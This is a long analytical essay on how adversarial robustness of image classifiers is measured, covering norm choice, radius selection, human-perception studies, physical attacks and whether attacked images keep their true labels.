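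Even if every image in the norm ball shares the original image's correct label, the ball may leave out most of the inputs that matter. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested the MNIST network with the best record at the time. Madry and colleagues had trained it to withstand L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues left the strokes of each digit alone and changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also found errors by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six tries and no knowledge of how the network worked.

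A larger radius would not have solved the problem. These changes were so big that a norm ball containing them would also contain images of other digits, and the definition would wrongly give those images the original image's label. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the paper, compares the situation to looking for a lost key only under the streetlight.

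Measured robust accuracy reflects only the failures that an attack finds. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the standard evaluation does not show which.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and radius as part of what "robust" means, and adds that neither of the norms it discusses is a perfect model of human perception. A robustness score is therefore incomplete without them, and a ranking may change if either one does. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks at a single reference radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the radius, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under L-infinity. They propose measuring robust accuracy over the whole range of radii and ranking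 each network by its distance from the best results at each one. This avoids an arbitrary choice of radius, but it also includes large radii, where the original image's label is least reliable for the perturbed image.

### From a low score to a fault in training

Even if all four substitutions hold, it takes a further inference to conclude from a low score that training went wrong. Mangal and colleagues give the most explicit argument for that inference. They call a network conceptually sound if it relies on features that people would accept as reasons for the answer. In their example, an unsound network labels a cat "dog" because there is a tennis ball in the picture, a shortcut like recognising cows by the grass. They argue that an adversarial perturbation is meaningless by construction, so a network that changes its answer in response must be using some feature that it should not use.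 Goodfellow makes a similar point using Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language.

An adversarial example shows that something is wrong with the network, provided that the perturbation really is meaningless. It doesn't show how much the network depends on the bad feature the attack exploits when it classifies ordinary images. A network could recognise most dogs by their shape and still have a weakness that an attack can exploit in every picture. The example also doesn't show where the fault comes from, which might be the training images, the loss, the type of network or the number of dimensions.

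Carlini and colleagues more cautiously suggest that adversarial examples reflect a fundamental difference between how people and machines make decisions. In some tasks where networks outperform people on ordinary images, perturbations can reduce a network's accuracy to the level of random guessing. They therefore treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance. A difference from people need not be a defect of training, although a network that people can fool so easily can hardly be called successful.

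The inference from a high score to good training has held up less well. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method would solve the norm-ball problem and also do well on inputs that are expensive to label. By 2018 the best scores came from training directly on the measure, and the resulting defences did not carry over to changes outside the ball. This weakens the score as evidence, because a network that does well on borrowed labels without training on them has probably learned something general, while one trained on exactly this test may have learned only how to do well on it.

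### When robustness is the goal

Much of this matters less for security. If an attacker can alter inputs slightly and profits when the network misclassifies them, the misclassification is itself the harm, whatever caused it, and the defender doesn't need to infer what the network learned. The attacker may need only a few such inputs, too few to affect average accuracy much.

The worst case can also matter without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search for failures might find it quickly. If such a search finds nothing, that is some evidence that the system is also unlikely to fail by accident.

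Gilmer and colleagues accept that security matters but doubt that attackers are bound by these constraints. They surveyed the literature on defences and found more than fifty papers with essentially the same setup, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small norm ball. They also looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that people could not detect at all, and found none.

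In their own examples, attackers have much more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The picture must stay watchable, but viewers watching for free will put up with cropping or a large border. A spammer can design an image from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement. People banned from a building can try any disguise that does not look suspicious to the guards, and can send whichever member of the group gets past the camera most easily. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition system anything.

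Gilmer and colleagues also examined the motivating examples in other papers. In one, a driver perturbs a licence plate to fool traffic cameras. People can review those photographs, so a clear spray that overexposes the plate would work better.

### The stop sign

In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). They calculated a pattern that would keep working as the camera's distance and angle changed, and designed it to look like graffiti, which people tend to ignore. Their classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car.

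Anyone can see the stickers on the sign, so this is a poor example of an attack that needs tiny changes. Gilmer and colleagues add that knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones.

Later tests on commercial cars show that a classifier can fail without the whole system failing. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. This seems to be partly because many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so an attack has to hide the sign at every moment when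 the car might detect it. However, one sign-recognition function failed every time.

### An attacker who fits the rules

*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) replies to Gilmer and colleagues with a case where an attacker has reason to keep perturbations small. Some ad-blockers recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network can download the ad-blocker and study it at leisure. It has to display the advertisement its client paid for, so it cannot try others until one gets through, and it does not want users to notice any change. Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven visual detectors they tested, with success rates of 100 per cent. In one attack, a Facebook user could upload an altered image that made the ad-blocker hide somebody else's post.

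This example is convincing, but documented cases of malicious use seem to be scarce. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, while others would not have achieved a real attacker's aims. For software that detects network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to escape detection.

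An attacker may not need perturbations. In the "test set attack" that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the attacker submits ordinary images until the network gets one wrong. Many defences against perturbations increase the error on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, gives a different view in a separate subsection. He argues that ordinary test sets do not reflect the conditions of use either, and that for security, how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than how much of the input space the errors fill. The right balance between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness to perturbations depends on how often attacks happen. In an ImageNet comparison that the paper reproduces, one defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if at least 7.1 per cent of inputs were attacks of the tested kind. A stronger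 attack would change that figure.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting work on small perturbations as a contribution to core machine learning instead of security, because "errors found by adversaries solving an optimization problem are still just errors". That is close to using adversarial examples to judge training. But dropping the security motive removes the main reason for counting one misclassified point in a norm ball as heavily as a mistake on an ordinary photograph. Researchers who want a generally better classifier must then say how much these errors matter compared with others. Gilmer and colleagues recommend testing networks on kinds of change that preserve an image's content but were not used in training.

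### The norm ball as a minimum requirement

The norm ball is usually defended as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues think that a network that fails within the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, though they concede that robustness within it does not imply robustness against those attacks. Mangal and colleagues likewise call robustness within the ball a minimal requirement for using a network safely where security is critical. They also doubt that anyone could write down the full set of images that mean the same thing to people. A second network could estimate similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

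The argument is most persuasive at very small radii, where the change is too small for an ordinary image file to record. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the much larger radius of 0.25 on MNIST by noting that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink. That reasoning is sound for digits but would not apply to photographs.

A minimum requirement of this kind can show that networks fall short, but it can't rank them. If one network fails on 40 per cent of test images and another on 60 per cent, both fall short. We could conclude that the first is better trained only if we knew that the second's extra failures reflect worse answers on the other inputs that matter, and the minimum-requirement argument gives no reason to expect this.

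## Choosing the norm and the radius

Two changes to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, show how much the choice of norm matters. The first moves every value up or down by 8/255, or eight brightness steps. The second turns one black pixel white, which moves its red, green and blue values from 0 to 1.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
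| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The two changes have almost the same L2 norm, but the first looks like a faint grain over the whole picture and the second like a bright dot. The dot's L-infinity norm is 32 times the grain's, while its L1 norm is 1/32 of the grain's.

An L0 limit lets an attacker change a few values by any amount but forbids changes to the rest, so it rules out brightening a whole photograph by even one step. An L-infinity limit lets every value change but caps each change, so it rules out drawing a new line in full contrast. L1 and L2 limits allow either small changes to every value or larger changes to a few. On CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, an L1 limit of 3 lets an attacker turn one black pixel white or change every value by about a quarter of a brightness step. The common L2 radius of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 steps in every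 value, or of half the full range in a single value. A given L2 radius allows a smaller uniform change on larger images, because changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 length of 0.87 (√3,072 × 4/255) on CIFAR-10 but 8.1 on a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels.

### Which norm copies labels best

For labels to be copied reliably, a norm should give short distances to changes that keep the class and long distances to changes that alter it. Goodfellow compared the norms in this way on MNIST, using the closest pair of digits from different classes under each norm and leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The last row of the table compares a 4 with a copy that has random noise added but is still easy to read.

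| Images compared | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7 (closest in L0) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 7 and a 9 (closest in L1) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| A 4 and a 9 (closest in L2) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9 (closest in L-infinity) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

In L2 the noisy 4 is 4.8 away from the original, while the closest 4 and 9 are only 2.83 apart. An L2 ball big enough to include the noisy 4 could also include a real 9, which the definition would label "4". In L-infinity the noisy 4 is closer, as it should be, at 0.3 from the original, while the closest 4 and 9 are 0.76 apart. The noise changes each of the 784 pixels by only about 0.15 on average, but L2 adds up the squares of all those changes. Turning a 4 into a 9 changes far fewer pixels, but some of the changes are large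 because they put ink where there was none, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) saw the same problem with L2 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their MNIST network had quite good accuracy at an L2 radius of 4.5, but they noted that the perturbed digits at that radius could confuse even a person.

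The table is good evidence for using L-infinity on MNIST, but noise is the kind of harmless change that suits this norm best. A single white speck in the corner of a digit image is just as harmless, and it has length 1 in every norm. That length is well below the distance between the nearest different digits in L0, L1 and L2, but above it in L-infinity. Goodfellow accepts that L0 and L1 do better on other examples and mainly wants to discourage L2.

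The argument against L2 is also weaker for photographs. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that the smallest distance between images of different classes, among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, was 3.61 in L2 and 0.27 in L-infinity. Grain of 8/255 moves an image by only 1.74 in L2 and 0.031 in L-infinity, so in both norms the grainy copy is closer to the original than any image of another class is. The reversal that counts against L2 on MNIST therefore does not occur at this radius.

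### Where the usual radii come from

The public RobustBench leaderboard uses a radius of 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity on ImageNet (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). On MNIST the usual radius is 0.3 in L-infinity.

The preference for L-infinity goes back to "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which limited the largest change to any one pixel value because image files round each value separately. But this reasoning supports a radius of only 1/255, an eighth of the 8/255 that became usual on CIFAR-10.

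The radius for MNIST is better justified because the pixels are nearly black and white. At 0.3, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, which still leaves a gap between them. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 without deriving either figure. They wanted the allowed changes to capture similarity as people see it, and left better ways of doing so to future research. They also noted that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which sets an upper limit. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports retraining their MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0 and finding that training failed above 0.3. So 0.3 was also about the largest radius at which the method worked, which may be part of why it stayed in use.

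Later papers mostly reused these numbers. Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds "established in the literature", which they say are chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, quote that sentence as the standard practice. The choice of norm has a similar history. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used p-norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that p-norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

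Using the same radius makes results comparable, but the usual radius can be too large to distinguish the networks being compared. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports an attack on a CIFAR-10 network at several L-infinity radii. The attack succeeded on 100 per cent of images at both 8/255 and 4/255, 94 per cent at 2/255, 56 per cent at 1/255 and 23 per cent at 0.5/255. Nearly all networks trained in the ordinary way score close to zero at 8/255, so comparing two of them at that radius gives almost no evidence of which is better trained. Comparing them at 1/255 might reveal a difference.

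### Taking the radius from the data

A less arbitrary way to choose the radius is to measure how far apart the classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the closest training images from different classes were 0.737 apart in L-infinity on MNIST and 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10. If the radius is less than half this distance, the balls around images of different classes cannot overlap, and a classifier could in principle label every training image correctly throughout its ball.

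*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) reports that half the smallest L-infinity distance between training images of different classes is 0.369 on MNIST and 0.106 on CIFAR-10. Both figures are above the usual radii. The paper also proves that a special two-layer network can reach perfect robust accuracy on a dataset separated in this way. The network acts as a nearest-neighbour classifier, giving each input the label of the closest stored image. Conflicting labels therefore cannot explain a low score on the training images at these radii. Doing well on new images is much harder, and storing the training set does not guarantee it.

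The measured distance depends on the images in the sample, and adding images can only reduce it or leave it unchanged. It was 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 0.88 for 10,000 MNIST digits, and both figures are larger than those for the full training sets. For a set of traffic signs, the smallest distance was only 0.07, and half of that is 0.035, barely more than 8/255. Even where the balls do not overlap, an image inside one of them may no longer show its original class.

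The measured distance is also a poor guide to the best perturbation size for training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) trained classifiers with perturbations of various sizes and compared the best size with the one based on class separation. The best size was about twice the class-separation value on a two-dimensional toy problem and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

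*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) observes that the L-infinity distance between two images in a dataset is nearly always close to 1, because at least one pixel is bright in one image and dark in the other. The paper therefore uses L2 to measure how far apart the classes are, even though it tests robustness in L-infinity. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that an image can be far from every other class and still be no closer to the rest of its own. For example, two people's 4s are typically almost 1 apart in L-infinity, so a ball of radius 0.3 around one person's 4 hardly ever includes anyone else's, even though the network will have to read new handwriting.

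### What people see

Changes inside the ball can be visible, but people should still give every image in it the same label. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter tested this with 399 participants in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018). Each participant labeled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network but not people, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount in the same norm, but in a way meant to mislead people too.

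For L0, a member of the team edited MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor. For L2 and L-infinity, an algorithm altered CIFAR-10 images to produce high or low structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to mislead people too |
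|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4.5 to 5 per cent of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The clearest result is for L0, where changing fewer than 5 per cent of the pixels was enough to turn one digit into another, and people were about as confident in their answers as before. Two images that are close in L0 therefore do not necessarily look similar, and the same was true of the other norms at the sizes tested.

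Those sizes were large, though. An L2 length of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's radius, and 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no accepted upper limit, and they concede that smaller changes might not mislead people. They took 0.1 from the panda paper, where it applied to preprocessed CIFAR-10 values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Values between 0 and 1 can vary that much only if nearly all of them are fully dark or bright, so the panda paper probably used a wider scale, on which 0.1 is a smaller change. The study refutes the general claim that closeness in a p-norm ensures similarity, but it does not test the radii now in use.

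The norms also fail in the other direction, because images that look alike can be far apart. Sharif and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, with slightly rotated and shifted versions of each. In both cases, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87. The L2 distance between the original dog and the rotated one was more than four times the distance between the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes. An L2 ball around the original dog that was large enough to include the rotated one would also include many pictures of other things.

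### When people notice a change

Sen and colleagues measured how strong a perturbation must be before people notice it, rather than before they label the image differently. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until they could just see it. The analysis included the 42 of 68 participants who passed all the attention checks.

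If people judged changes by a p-norm, every just-noticeable change to the same photograph would have the same length. Testing each p separately would be endless, but Sen and colleagues found a way to test all of them together. If a perturbation changes s values by the same amount a, its length is

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

Two perturbations with the same s should therefore become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is, but they did not in two comparisons where every perturbation changed 288 values. On the cat, the median participant noticed changes to red values at a = 62 on the 0 to 255 scale when they were scattered at random, and at a = 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. On the panda, people noticed a change to all three colours of 96 pixels at a = 31, but a change to only the red values of 288 pixels at a = 57.5.

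The closest fit came from p = 3, which hardly anyone uses, and even there the lengths varied considerably. This study undermines only the claim that every change within a p-norm ball is invisible. It matters less for judging training than the study by Sharif and colleagues, because a person can notice a coloured patch on a cat's face and still have no doubt that it is a cat.

### Sets of transformations

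One alternative is to list changes that do not alter the class and test those directly. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10 per cent of the image's width and height. They tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 combinations in all, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination. Accuracy fell from 99 to 26 per cent on MNIST, from 93 to 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 76 to 31 per cent on ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to 7 per cent when a black border kept the whole picture in view, so the cause was not that parts of the picture had moved out of the frame.

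Failures under rotation and shift are easier to interpret than failures under pixel noise. Cameras tilt and objects sit off-centre without any attacker, and a cat turned by 20 degrees is still plainly a cat. Even one random rotation and shift per image reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 61 per cent. The set of rotations and shifts also has only three dimensions, so a computer can cover it fairly thoroughly, which is impossible for a ball in 3,072 dimensions.

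The drawback is that the set covers so little that a network could classify every rotated or shifted image correctly and still fail after a change in lighting. Croce and colleagues list other candidates, including changes of colour and Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move and how far. Someone has to choose limits for each. Engstrom and colleagues suggest combining rotations and shifts with small pixel changes. Sharif and colleagues warn that combining measures does not necessarily remove their faults. If an image counts as similar when it is within the limit for any one measure, the combination includes every dissimilar image that any of them wrongly includes, and if it has to be within all the limits, the combination excludes every similar image that any of them wrongly excludes.

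### Learned distances

Another alternative is to let a neural network measure similarity. The best-known version, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), feeds both images through a network and compares the activity in its layers. If φ(x) is the list of these activations, scaled so that no layer dominates because of its size, the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

LPIPS is also an L2 distance, but it compares a network's internal activations for two images instead of their pixels. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compared it with human judgments. Participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a short blank in between, and said whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference.

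Sen and colleagues had rejected a similar kind of distance. In their study, just-noticeable changes to the macaw had a median distance of 1.8 when they affected scattered red values and 13.6 when they followed an attack on the network. The two studies' results are compatible. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of a different network, where an attack has its greatest effect. Laidlaw and colleagues used several layers and correlated averages for whole attacks, and a high correlation between averages can hide large errors on individual images.

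In practice, one LPIPS radius can cover many kinds of change. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on perturbations within an LPIPS radius, using 100 of the ImageNet classes, and tested it on five other kinds of attack, including pixel changes, distortions and recolouring. It classified 32.5 per cent of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3 per cent for a network trained on L2 perturbations and 0.5 per cent for one trained on L-infinity perturbations. But its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.6 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for the L-infinity network and 89.1 per cent for an ordinary one. It was also less accurate than the L-infinity network under L-infinity attacks, at 45.0 per cent against 55.7. Under the strongest attack within the LPIPS radius, its accuracy was only 2.4 per cent.

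Older perceptual measures such as SSIM don't use neural networks, but they have their own faults. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 (1 means identical) between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy. The rotated horse scored 0.36 against the original.

A learned distance may also share the weakness it is supposed to measure. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) make this objection to distances built from ordinary classifiers. Their own distance measures a small step in image space by how far it moves the activations in several layers of networks already trained to resist perturbations, so changes that barely affect those networks count as short. They developed it to find meaningful counterfactual explanations, not to score classifiers. Using it for scores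 would be somewhat circular, because networks are usually made robust by training on perturbations inside a norm ball, and the distance would still partly depend on the norm and radius chosen for that training.

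## Checking that the true label stays the same inside the ball

If an image inside the ball has a different true label from the original, the score counts a network as wrong for changing its answer to the new label and as right for keeping the old one. Attacks search only for images that change the network's answer, so they never find the cases where it should have changed its answer but didn't.

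On the interval, the classifier with its boundary at 0.60 labels 0.47 and everything within 0.05 of it "low", so 0.47 counts as a success under robust accuracy. But the points from 0.5 to 0.52 are in that ball and are truly "high". The classifier mislabels them all, and robust accuracy does not include these errors when it scores 0.47.

### Changes that a network ignores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called a perturbed input x′ an invariance-based adversarial example if its true label differs from that of the original input x, c(x′) ≠ c(x), but the classifier gives both the same label, f(x′) = f(x).

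To find them in photographs, Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can also run backwards. Its output contains as many numbers as the image, but only 1,000 of these, the class scores, determine the label. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same class scores as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5 per cent, similar to the 30.4 per cent of ResNet-18, a common design. A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary network. Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the usual loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence for the label but not for using the rest. The network that told stars from moons by their location also left other evidence unused.

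These pictures are far from the originals. Without a distance limit, the idea also becomes rather trivial, because any 3 that a network labels "8" is an invariance-based adversarial example for every 8 it gets right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore added the condition that x′ lies in the norm ball around x. They also required x′ to show a recognisable class, which excludes static. The error-region definition already covers these inputs, but the prediction-change and original-label definitions miss them.

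*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier workshop paper by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), gives a simple example. Suppose an MNIST classifier rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Most L-infinity perturbations below 0.5 then have no effect, so the classifier is very robust by the usual measure. But someone can turn a 1 into a clearly readable 4 by adding strokes in a grey just below 0.5. Rounding removes the strokes, so the classifier still processes the image as the original 1.

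### Redrawing digits inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to alter MNIST test digits so that people would read them as different digits, regardless of which network was later tested. For each test digit, their algorithm tried small rotations, shifts and changes of size on training digits from other classes, and chose the closest result as a target. Under L-infinity, it then moved every pixel towards the target as far as the radius allowed. Under L0, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied over only the clusters needed to make a plausible new digit, about 26 pixels on average. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

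Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They had no trouble with the unaltered ones: all of them agreed on 98 out of 100, and over 90 per cent agreed on the other two. The altered digits gave these results:

| Limit on the change | Made by | Digits that people read as a different one |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | algorithm | 55% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | algorithm | 21% |
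| L-infinity, 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | algorithm | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | hand | 88% |

According to the paper, a digit counted as changed if at least 70 per cent of people agreed on the new label. That can't be quite right for the L0 row, because the counts of changed, unchanged and disputed digits add up to 107 when there were only 100 digits. The workshop version gives 48 changed digits under L0 and 14 under L-infinity at the 70 per cent threshold, so the paper's figures of 55 and 21 probably count digits for which the most common answer was a new label.

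Even 14 per cent is a lot at 0.3, the usual MNIST radius. This radius leaves a gap between black and white pixels, but people can evidently read a digit drawn in greys. A classifier that always agreed with people could have a robust accuracy of at most 86 per cent at this radius by the strictest count, or 74 per cent based on the hand-made digits.

At 0.4 the consequences are stranger. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certificate that its robust accuracy at this radius was at least 87 per cent. On the 100 digits made by the algorithm, it gave the original label 96 times but agreed with people only 63 per cent of the time. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with them 12 per cent of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it uses borrowed labels. If 87 per cent of digits have a ball in which the answer never changes, and 88 per cent have a ball containing a different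 digit, then at least 75 per cent have both, and the network is certain to be wrong somewhere in each of those balls. (This assumes that the 50 hand-made digits are typical.)

Training for robustness seems to have made the networks agree with people less often about the altered digits. The best evidence is a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at L-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, and the decline was already visible at radii below 0.1. Their comparison with a single undefended network is less convincing. On the digits changed at 0.3, that network agreed with people 33 per cent of the time and a network trained at 0.3 never did, but the comparison used only about 21 digits. In the workshop paper, the undefended network never agreed with people on such digits either.

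### Why too large a ball teaches errors

For an image x, let ε*(x) be the length of the smallest perturbation that turns it into a recognisable member of another class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖r‖ : c(x + r) is a class other than c(x) }

Training for robustness at radius ε uses the label c(x) everywhere in the ball. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains an image of another class, and the label is wrong there. If ε is smaller, the label is correct throughout the ball, but the training leaves out harmless changes longer than ε. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. A perturbation with an L2 length of 19 can replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. No L2 ball around the photograph can therefore include the noisy image and leave out the pineapple.

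A better distance would help, and a perfect one would put every image of the same class closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem, because anyone who had it could always label a new image correctly by finding the closest labelled one. Learned distances such as LPIPS can reduce the problem, but building one that removed it would require the same knowledge that the robustness score is supposed to test for.

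A network can be trained to give the same label throughout a ball in which the true label changes, and still classify 99 per cent of ordinary MNIST digits correctly. This is possible because MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the dataset contains hardly any of the images that the training mislabels. The network can also learn features that are robust and predictive in the dataset but have little to do with the digit. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, but presumably a useless one in handwriting generally.

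Tramèr and colleagues also show this in a toy problem, slightly simplified here. The true class is the sign of the first feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. The second feature is +1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in 99 per cent of the data. A classifier that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of 99 per cent at an L-infinity radius of 0.99, because no allowed change can reverse that feature's sign. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature, which is also allowed, reverses the true class without affecting the classifier's output. The classifier has learned the wrong feature despite its high robust accuracy.

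Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made such shortcuts harder to use. It brought the networks' answers on the altered digits closer to people's, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

### The images that beat the best CIFAR-10 network

MNIST digits are unusually easy to redraw, so these results are weak evidence about photographs at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied that case in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They had trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 93.68 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly without an attack and 73.71 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The accuracy under attack was about three points above the previous record. They then asked people what they saw in all 2,629 images that the network got wrong under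 attack.

Three members of the research team labelled the attacked images on a web page, in batches of 100 and at their own pace. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, also judged the attacked versions.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. A single match was otherwise not enough, because people who see nothing recognisable still sometimes guess right. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. These images showed a wrong class quite clearly, such as a horse altered to look like a dog, while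 the rest showed nothing clear.

The average person labelled about 64 per cent of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, an accuracy 25 per cent lower than on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 labelled 44 per cent correctly. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, as the network had.

| | All test images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
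|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human figure of 90.46 per cent is close to where the team's extrapolation from smaller training runs levelled off. On this evidence, a perfect score at 8/255 is not a sensible goal, because it would require a network to label some images of dogs as horses.

However, the network is about 17 points behind people in both columns. Invalid images make up 28 per cent of its recorded failures, but removing them raises the human score by about as much as the network's. The other 1,902 failures are still real mistakes, because at least some judges could read those images.

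The study used only three human judges, all from the team, and the web page told them that the images were perturbed. The count of 727 also depends on the rule for validity. The network misclassified 632 test images without any attack, nearly a quarter of the 2,629, and some of these may have been hard to read from the start.

The assumption about the other 7,371 images matters more. Nobody looked at them, so 90.46 per cent is an optimistic estimate for people. The assumption may also inflate the network's score, since some of the balls it passed could contain images of another class that it still gives the original label. Removing invalid images only from the failures can only raise the score. An attack that ends at an invalid image may also have gone through a valid adversarial example on the way, in which case the result should still count as a failure. So 79.49 per cent is more likely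 to be too high than too low.

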